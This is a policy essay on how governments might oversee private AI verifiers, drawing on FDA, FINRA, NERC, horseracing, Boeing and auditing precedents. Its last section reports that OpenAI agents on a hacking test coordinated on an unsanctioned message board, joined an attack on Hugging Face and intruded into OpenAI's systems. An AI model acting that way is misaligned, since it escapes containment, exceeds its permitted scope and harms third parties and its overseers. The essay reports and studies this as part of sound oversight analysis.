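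A 2023 study by Joshua Daval and colleagues considered only human drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the applications that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. By this measure the FDA looks more lenient than its committees. The studies' results may differ because the earlier one also covered medical devices and included more decisions about products already on sale. Both studies suggest that the FDA usually follows the votes, though some of the agreement must come from the FDA and its advisers reading the same evidence. The FDA also decides when to consult its committees, and the number of meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

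The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 ten of the eleven committee members voted that the drug's one successful trial wasn't enough to show it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it in June 2021 based on a proxy measure, its effect on plaques in the brain. Three committee members resigned. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted payment mostly to patients in clinical trials. The committee couldn't stop the approval, but its public votes gave doctors and insurers a reason to be sceptical.

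### Who can dismiss the experts?

A panel with real power needs to answer to someone. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), a case about the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of sixteen volunteer experts. Most private health insurers must pay the full cost of any preventive service that the Task Force recommends strongly enough. Braidwood, a Texas company that objected on religious grounds to covering drugs that prevent HIV, argued that the members had so much power that the president had to appoint them and the Senate had to confirm them.

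The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that the members' positions were constitutional because the health secretary was their superior, able to remove them at will and to review and block their recommendations before these took effect. The law described the task force as "independent" and free from political pressure "to the extent practicable", but the majority decided that this didn't prevent removal. A legislature that wants to protect experts from dismissal therefore can't rely on the word "independent".

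There is a good democratic argument for the Court's position. The task force's recommendations raise insurance costs for millions of people, who can't vote out its members but can vote against the president whose secretary supervises the task force. However, that supervisory power also lets a secretary replace experts just because their conclusions are inconvenient.

Less than three weeks before the ruling, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US government. Insurers must cover vaccines that the government recommends on the committee's advice. Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had destroyed public trust in the committee, and that without the dismissals the new administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. Two days after the dismissals, he named eight replacements.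 In December 2025 the new committee voted to end the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine.

Conflicts of interest were a weak reason for dismissing the whole committee. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Kennedy was more candid about what was at stake when he gave his other reason, but if every administration accepted that reason, the committee's advice would change with each election.

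Democrats have also dismissed whole panels. In 2021 the EPA under President Biden removed every member of the clean air committee, arguing that the previous administration had politicised it. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed their successors. Each dismissal gives the next administration a reason to do the same, even if it would have preferred a stable panel.

The table compares four of these arrangements.

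| | EU scientific panel | US reactor safeguards committee | US clean air committee | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Commission, after a public call | Nuclear regulator | Head of the EPA | Anthropic agrees to work with METR |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Four years | Usually two or three years | Set by agreement |
| Removal | For breaking rules on independence or confidentiality | Statute gives no grounds | Head of the EPA has dismissed everyone twice since 2021 | Anthropic can stop cooperating |
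| Disclosure of interests | Public | To the regulator | To the EPA | No legal requirement |
| Access to company secrets | Through the AI Office, which can refuse | Through the regulator | Rarely needed | Similar to an employee's since October 2026 |
| Publication | Opinions, without secrets | Reports, without secrets | Advice | Reviews, after any redactions |
| Duty to respond | A decision on each alert, normally within two weeks | Staff reply by custom | Written reasons for important departures | None |

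None of the four combines deep access, protection from dismissal and a public response. The EU panel has the strongest formal protection but weak access. METR has the deepest access, but that access is also the easiest to withdraw.

### Should a panel's finding bind the government?

A government may have bad reasons to ignore a warning. The Commission might close an alert to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, and a US state might ignore one to avoid driving away a large employer. If the panel's finding took effect automatically, companies would have less to gain from lobbying politicians. They would also take the panel's questions more seriously if its finding could delay a release.

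But a finding that a model is "too dangerous" is partly a political decision about acceptable risk. Binding power would also make seats on the panel more valuable to industry and politicians, who would try harder to fill them. It might also make the panel less willing to give warnings. Members can vote for an EU alert on reasonable suspicion because the only immediate result is that officials look into the matter. They might want something close to proof before voting to shut down a service used by a billion people.

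Binding findings also make it harder to protect members of a US federal panel from removal. In *Braidwood*, the members' recommendations had legal force, and the Court accepted that power because the secretary controlled the members. Congress probably has more freedom to protect members who only give advice. The constitutional clause in the case doesn't apply to state officials, so California could give a board binding power and secure terms if its own constitution allowed this.

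One compromise would treat factual and political questions differently. If a panel found that a test didn't measure what a developer claimed, the developer would have to stop relying on that test until it produced better evidence. If the panel thought a model too dangerous to release, it would issue a warning, and the government would have to publish its decision and reasons by a fixed date. If the danger were urgent, a large majority of the panel might be able to delay the release for a few weeks unless a minister publicly overruled them. A false alarm would still be expensive, but the delay would be temporary.

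This keeps an elected government responsible for the final decision, but the protection is weak if a minister can replace the panel before it votes. Ministers could keep the power to overrule findings but lose the power to dismiss members without cause. The Supreme Court might not accept this for a US federal panel, because the majority in *Braidwood* relied on both powers.

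## What powers must a government keep over a private regulator?

Suppose a government lets a private body write the tests that AI developers must run before releasing a model. The government could keep nine powers over that body, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. It can choose the body, which is the power of designation. This keeps out applicants who are incompetent or too close to industry, but it does nothing about a body that gets worse later.
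2. It can require regular reports. These may reveal a backlog or a shortage of staff, but the body writes them itself and can leave out its mistakes.
3. It can inspect the body by reading its files, interviewing its staff and repeating some of its tests. This exposes careless work but doesn't correct it.
4. It can insist on approving each rule before the rule takes effect. This stops a bad new rule, but not a missing or outdated one.
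5. It can send a rule back, or order the body to write one on a particular subject. This can fill a gap, though the body may work slowly or do the minimum.
6. It can rewrite the rules itself. This corrects almost any fault in a rule, provided officials know enough to write a better one.
7. It can overturn single decisions. This protects a developer that the body has treated unfairly. It rarely corrects leniency, because a developer that passed undeservedly won't appeal, so the government also needs the power to reopen cases on its own initiative.
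8. It can control the budget or the board. This can change the body's priorities, but it also lets politicians punish the body for unwelcome findings.
9. It can withdraw the designation. This gets rid of a body that nothing else can fix, but it leaves developers without a regulator unless another one is ready.

The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones, since officials who never inspect a body won't know that its rules need rewriting. A threat to withdraw a body's approval may not be credible, as with the credit rating agencies, so a government also needs milder penalties, such as the temporary suspensions that California's new law allows.

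### Four American regulators

The United States has several private regulators with different degrees of public control. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, which regulates about 3,000 brokerage firms. The SEC also oversees the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

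The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to prevent blackouts. Electricity companies could ignore the standards until Congress made them enforceable, after a 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC. The newest of the four is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which regulates doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

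| Can the government... | SEC over FINRA | SEC over PCAOB | FERC over NERC | FTC over the horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the body? | Yes | No, Congress created it | Yes | No, Congress named it |
| Approve rules in advance? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrite rules? | Yes | Yes | No, but it can order a new standard | Yes, since December 2022 |
| Overturn penalties? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
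| Approve the budget? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control the board? | It can remove directors for misconduct | It appoints and removes members | No | No |
| Enforce the rules itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, according to one appeals court |
| Withdraw the body's role? | Yes | In part | Yes | No, only Congress can |

The SEC has the tightest control over the PCAOB. The board is legally a non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and ruled that the SEC must be able to dismiss its members at will. The SEC removed the chair, William Duhnke, in 2021, and the next permanent chair, Erica Williams, resigned in 2025 at the SEC chair's request. Both left within months of a new SEC chair taking office, so the supervision of auditors, like official advice on vaccines, can change after an election.

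FERC has less control over the content of NERC's standards, since it can order a standard but can't write one. The process can still be quick once FERC acts. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. FERC didn't order a standard on physical security until March 2014, but it gave NERC 90 days to deliver one, and NERC took 77.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that electricity companies vote on NERC's standards, and in 2010 FERC objected that they could vote down a standard it had ordered. NERC then gave its trustees a way to adopt an ordered standard even if the companies rejected it. The second, more serious weakness is that FERC may never order a standard that is needed. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants in Texas, and a joint report by FERC and NERC staff recommended that plants prepare better for winter, but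 neither body required it. Another freeze in February 2021 caused blackouts and at least 246 deaths by Texas's count. FERC had the power to order standards on preparing for cold weather throughout this period, but it approved the first mandatory ones six months after the 2021 freeze.

The FTC can rewrite the horseracing authority's rules but has little control over the organisation itself. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation over the authority, lists three powers that the SEC has over FINRA but the FTC lacks over the authority: enforcing the rules itself, ending the body's official role and removing its directors. In September 2026 Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and control of technology (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own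 Regulator*). If a review found the directors incompetent, the FTC could change the rules they work under but couldn't remove them.

Churchill Downs is also one of the companies the authority regulates. After receiving a bill for about $2 million, it persuaded a federal court in April 2026 that the authority had used an arbitrary formula to charge racetracks fees. Its complaints may be justified, but a company can also use a regulator's supervisor to pressure the regulator. The supervisor therefore has to distinguish a badly run regulator from one that is merely unpopular with the industry.

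### From a draft to a binding rule

Congress directed the horseracing authority to write rules for its own investigations, including subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), access to racetracks and records, hearings and penalties. The authority drafted an enforcement rule and sent it to the FTC, which published it on 26 January 2022 and gave the public two weeks to comment.

The FTC had 60 days from publication to decide on the rule. It had to approve the rule if it was consistent with the Horseracing Act and the FTC's own rules, even if officials would have preferred a different policy. Otherwise, the FTC had to reject it and recommend changes, and the authority could try again. On 25 March the FTC approved the rule but directed the authority to modify parts of it, according to Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, the US government's account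 to the Supreme Court.

At that time, the FTC couldn't replace a lawful rule that it considered unwise. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, closely following the wording of the SEC's power over FINRA. The FTC must still approve a rule that meets the legal test, but can then start its own process to change or abolish it. The authority's opponents point out that the rule can stay in force in the meantime. For AI, a delay of several months could outlast the model that the rule was meant to cover.

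In December 2025 the FTC approved the authority's own proposal to change the enforcement rule. The authority now needs the FTC's permission before it issues a subpoena or sues to enforce the rules. The change made little practical difference to the authority, since it had told the Supreme Court in 2024 that it had never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. But it helped the authority in court, where opponents argued that these powers made the whole arrangement unconstitutional.

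### The private nondelegation doctrine

Their argument rested on the private nondelegation doctrine, which is a constitutional rule that a private body may help a federal agency regulate only if the agency stays in charge. The doctrine's main precedents are two Supreme Court cases about coal.

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let part of the coal industry regulate the rest. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of more than half the miners agreed on maximum working hours, every other producer had to accept those hours. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave companies power over their own competitors.

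Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the commission set the prices and supervised the boards, even though the producers could still do most of the work.

The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025). American telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025) explains that a private non-profit calculates the rate they must pay each quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews and approves it. The Court upheld the scheme by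 six votes to three, reasoning that the non-profit advises the FCC and must follow its rules, and that the FCC can review all the non-profit's decisions afresh.

Under the FCC's rules, the non-profit's figures count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. The doctrine therefore seems to require that an agency be able to overrule a private body, even if it almost never does.

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the Horseracing Act because the FTC couldn't rewrite the authority's rules. Congress responded by amending the law a month later. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept its system for making rules, but they disagree about enforcement.

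In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit again ruled that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The authority can investigate, search and fine people "all without the FTC's say-so" (quoted in TDN, *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*, 2026). The court considered later review by the FTC inadequate because the authority would already have used its power by then.

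The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It held that the FTC stays in charge because it can write rules in advance that limit the authority's investigations, and can reconsider any penalty afresh.

Part of the disagreement is over whether courts should strike down the enforcement provisions as a whole, as the challengers asked. The government replies that a law survives such a challenge if at least some uses of it are valid. Sauer and colleagues give the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, and an FTC judge can watch the same video and reverse the penalty. In that case, the authority has in effect only made a recommendation.

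This is convincing for a video, but less so for a search, which the FTC can't undo. Suspensions are also a problem because they can stay in force during an appeal unless the FTC or its judge pauses them, and trainers who can't work for months may lose clients even if they win the appeal. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington took a narrower approach. It held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion might put the firm out of business first. But the court allowed FINRA's proceedings to continue. This seems a sensible compromise, since it requires public review before the penalty that would be hardest to reverse, but doesn't stop all private enforcement.

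The Supreme Court could settle the matter. Oklahoma and its allies asked it in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the authority and the federal government asked it in August to review the Fifth Circuit's. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the authority could keep working in most places.

Some critics want a stricter requirement. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers. The Supreme Court applied the Appointments Clause to the preventive services panel in *Braidwood*. If courts accepted Berry's argument, supervision by an agency wouldn't be enough, and many private regulators would have to become more like the PCAOB.

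In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's independence from the president, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reported. The president can therefore use the FTC to influence the private regulators it supervises, much as the health secretary can influence the preventive services panel.

### Could a private AI standard become law by itself?

Suppose Congress required every frontier developer to follow "the latest edition" of a private safety standard. The committee that writes the standard could change developers' legal duties by publishing a new edition. The law would be open to challenge under *Carter Coal*, especially if developers' employees sat on the committee and could write requirements that were harder for smaller competitors to meet.

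It is safer for a federal agency to adopt a particular edition of the private standard after public comment. The agency would also need the power to amend the standard and to review penalties. Federal agencies that write private standards into their regulations already have to name an edition, so a later edition isn't binding until the agency adopts it.

This takes time, and an AI standard may need frequent updates. Under the SEC's partial solution, some changes to FINRA's rules, such as changes to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI agency could treat new test questions or corrections to software the same way. Changes in the level of risk a developer may accept should wait for public review, because they are political decisions.

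A voluntary scheme like Ball's is less open to challenge under the doctrine, since no company has to join. But if certification by a private body blocked a fraud victim's lawsuit, the victim, who never agreed to the scheme, could argue that a private decision had taken away a legal right. A court might accept the arrangement if a public agency had approved the standard first, though no court has decided such a case.

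The federal doctrine mainly limits Congress and federal agencies, but US states have their own versions, some of them strict. A Pennsylvania law required doctors to assess injured workers using the most recent edition of a guide from the American Medical Association, a private body. In 2017 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because it let the association change the rules for workers' compensation without any public decision. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming a specific edition. An AI law that referred to the latest ISO standard would have much the same defect.

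The Texas Supreme Court weighs eight factors, including whether a public body reviews the private body's actions and whether the private body has a financial interest in them. It introduced these factors in 1997, when it struck down the powers of a foundation run by cotton growers to charge other growers for pest control. California's leading case, *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), requires the legislature to settle the fundamental policy and provide a way to ensure that others carry it out properly. The same AI scheme could therefore be lawful in one US state and unlawful in another.

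### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had far more legal control over Boeing's certification work than the FTC has over the horseracing authority. The FAA could inspect the work, reject it or take it back. It still approved an aircraft even though FAA engineers didn't understand the plane's most dangerous software.

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees act on its behalf in checking that aircraft meet its rules. In 2009 Boeing joined a system that let it select and manage these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 people. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

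Delegation made sense for familiar parts of the aircraft, but the 737 MAX also had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

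The inspector general found that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA documents explaining the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't. Boeing also asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed didn't know how powerful the software had become.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds, a delay that Boeing's engineers judged would be catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this result but didn't report it to the FAA.

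These employees had reasons to keep quiet, because Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did this work, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for similar reasons, killing 157. Poor information explains the original approval better than the decision to keep the aircraft flying, since the FAA had both the estimate and the power to ground it.

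Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and about any later changes to these systems. The FAA can't delegate its review of a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The agency must also approve each employee who does delegated work and give these employees advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the work can face penalties.

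These changes address the causes well because they affect what the FAA is told and whom employees fear, instead of just adding another power to overrule Boeing. An AI law could copy the duty to report changes. Otherwise, a developer might show a verifier one version of a safeguard and weaken it before release, without either side lying.

How well the reforms have worked is less clear. An expert panel required by the same act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit that does the delegated work, but that managers could still retaliate against its members. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out four bolts. Federal investigators blamed Boeing's poor supervision of its workers and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated problems in the factory. The blowout resulted from a failure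 of manufacturing rather than design approval, so the 2020 reforms weren't aimed at it, but the FAA had again been too slow to act on what its inspections found.

The FAA has had more success taking back one task at a time. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and had its own inspectors issue it. Boeing could still build and sell aircraft, so the penalty was mild enough to maintain for six years. In September 2025 the FAA began returning the task, with Boeing and government inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

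## Do private verifiers tell the truth about the firms that pay them?

If a company chooses and pays the outside verifier that checks it, the verifier has much the same conflict of interest as Boeing's employees did. A company that expects a bad result can hire a more lenient verifier next year, so a reputation for leniency wins business. SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

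### How competition rewards leniency

Suppose ten AI developers each need a yearly certificate, and four of them have a seriously faulty system. Two verifiers each have five of these developers as clients, two of them with faulty systems, and charge $1 million per audit. A careful audit costs the verifier $700,000 and always finds the fault. A lenient audit costs $600,000 because it skips the hardest tests, and every system passes.

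If both verifiers are careful, each earns $1.5 million a year. If one becomes lenient, its rival's two clients with faulty systems switch to it. The lenient verifier then earns $400,000 from each of seven clients, or $2.8 million, while the careful verifier earns $900,000 from its remaining three. The careful verifier can raise its profit to $2 million by becoming lenient too and winning its clients back. Both verifiers then pass faulty systems, although nobody has offered a bribe.

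A government could change the rules one at a time:

- **Random assignment.** The government gives each verifier five developers, whatever it reports. Leniency no longer attracts clients, but a developer that fails might dispute the bill. If both faulty clients withhold $400,000, a careful verifier's profit falls to $700,000.
- **Pooled fees.** Developers pay into a fund, which pays verifiers the same fee for every report. A careful verifier earns $1.5 million again, but a lenient one earns $2 million because it skips the expensive tests.
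- **Back-checks.** The government repeats one audit in five, so it exposes an average of one lenient audit per verifier per year. Exposure alone costs the verifier nothing.
- **Penalties.** The government fines a verifier $1 million for each lenient audit it exposes. Being careful finally pays better.

| Rules in force | Yearly profit if careful | Yearly profit if lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose and pay; rival is careful | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |
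| Developers choose and pay; rival is lenient | $0.9 million | $2 million |
| Random assignment | $0.7 million | $2 million |
| Random assignment and pooled fees | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| The same, with back-checks | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| The same, with back-checks and fines | $1.5 million | $1 million on average |

The fine wouldn't be enough by itself. If developers still chose their verifiers, a verifier with a lenient rival would earn $900,000 by being careful and an average of $1 million, after fines, by being lenient. The back-checks would also have to be accurate. If they detected only half of the lenient audits, a verifier would earn $1.5 million whether it was careful or lenient.

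Competition has made vehicle inspections more lenient. In a 2013 study of 28 million emissions tests, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is a problem for regulatory markets, because private regulators may also compete on leniency even though, like the testing stations, they aren't supposed to.

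### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

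Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

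Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

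Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the trial didn't just attract more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the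 limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to fear an honest audit.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues also warn that over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

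The trial is strong evidence that a verifier's honesty depends on the terms of its work, but AI evaluations would be harder to back-check. Two people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare numbers, whereas two evaluators of an AI model may get different results because they used different software or amounts of computing power. A disagreement therefore doesn't show that either was dishonest. The developer would also have to keep an exact copy of the model, or the second evaluator might test a newer version. Back-checks would work best for simple questions, such as whether the verifier ran the tests it claimed to run.

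### Hospitals, mortgages and breast implants

To receive Medicare payments, US hospitals must pass a state inspection or obtain private accreditation. Most choose accreditation by the Joint Commission, a non-profit that the hospitals pay. Medicare has state inspectors re-inspect a sample of accredited hospitals, which makes this one of the few private verification systems whose results are regularly checked.

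In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on 500 of these re-inspections. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those hospitals. Medicare could do little about this, because the law guaranteed the Joint Commission's role until Congress changed it in 2008.

The comparison doesn't prove that the hospitals' fees made the Joint Commission lenient, since its inspectors might have used different methods. The missed deficiencies may also have mattered less than they seem to. In a 2018 study, Miranda Lam and colleagues found that 10.2% of patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at hospitals that only US states inspected. Accredited hospitals differ in other ways, so accreditation may not explain the lower death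 rate, but there is no sign that government inspection kept patients safer.

Credit ratings offer clearer evidence of how payment affects a verifier's judgment. Before 2008, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings may have been honest mistakes, because few people expected house prices to fall so far. Günter Strobl and Han Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, provide stronger evidence by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

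A verifier can also fail without lying if it checks too little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that PIP paid, had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing.

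In 2017 the EU's highest court held that private verifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. That left verifiers with little reason to look for evidence their clients would dislike. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years. An AI test is like an announced visit when the developer supplies the model and knows the date. Developers would find it harder to rig a surprise test of the version that customers use.

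### How should a government pay private AI regulators?

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use game theory to argue that paying regulators for every violation they find would backfire. In their model, a private regulator can spend one unit of profit on good tools, which catch an unsafe AI company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. AI companies are racing to bring a product to market, and skipping safety work makes them faster. They can see how good their regulator is before deciding whether to skip that work.

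Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. Companies facing a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounty and loses the one unit it invested. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even, so regulators stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe.

Now suppose the government pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this a "vigilant incentive". A good regulator deters its companies from being unsafe, so it keeps the payment and makes a profit of 0.2. A lazy regulator's companies are unsafe, so it loses the payment and breaks even. Investing in the tools is now profitable, as long as the payment is larger than their cost.

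The incentive fails if companies would be unsafe under any regulator. Two companies race at a time, so a good regulator catches both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Its expected profit is 1.2 × 0.36 − 1, or about −0.57, so it does better by giving up. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this because, in their model, companies ignore good regulators mainly when the risk is low and speed is valuable, and society may then prefer them to hurry. An equally capable government regulator would prevent more dangerous shortcuts, but it would also slow companies down when the risk didn't justify it.

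This advantage is less convincing if other people bear the harm. A company might ignore a large risk to the public because it wouldn't pay for the damage, and private regulators would then give up just when the public needed them. Bova and colleagues find that direct harm to outsiders strengthens the case for a regulatory market but doesn't change how the companies in their model behave.

The model also leaves out the main temptation in the earlier example, since its companies don't shop for lenient regulators and nobody offers bribes. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that companies might reward regulators for approving their systems, and that these rewards could outweigh anything the government pays. The government must also monitor AI companies itself to find out when a regulator has missed something. The model is most useful as a warning against bounties, including informal ones. For example,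 a verifier that builds its reputation on exposing scandals has less reason to keep improving once companies start to behave.

### Who verifies AI today?

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, attributes the strongest independent work to a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Another commentary, in Fortune (2026), points out that most experts on frontier AI safety work for the developers. Barnes, METR's founder, writes that METR has to compete with the developers for staff, because judging a developer's arguments requires people who understand its latest research.

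*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes second-party assessors, who have a contract with the company they assess, from third-party assessors, who don't. By this definition, a verifier that a developer hires to comply with a law is a second party, even if the law calls it independent.

METR avoids the problem of fees. It says it gets most of its money from donations and accepts none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers. It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office and receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute. Lack of money isn't forcing it to compromise. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

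But developers can still withhold access. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), and any of the four companies could have refused.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was running thousands of AI agents on a hacking test that was meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

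The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, far too much to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The $400,000 of free OpenAI credits paid for their experiments, which used a model related to one involved in the attack.

The credits were probably less of a problem than they look. METR couldn't keep them as profit, and $400,000 is less than 1% of what it had just raised. That also means METR could have paid for them and removed the doubt, although it uses free credits in its other work too and the total may be much larger. The choice of model is a separate concern, because a related model might have the same blind spots as the agents it was analysing, and paying for the credits wouldn't fix that.

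OpenAI's control over the investigation was more important than the credits. It chose the dates that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued afterwards. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, lists other subjects that the agreement excluded: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. A government would want answers to all of these. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had over 100.

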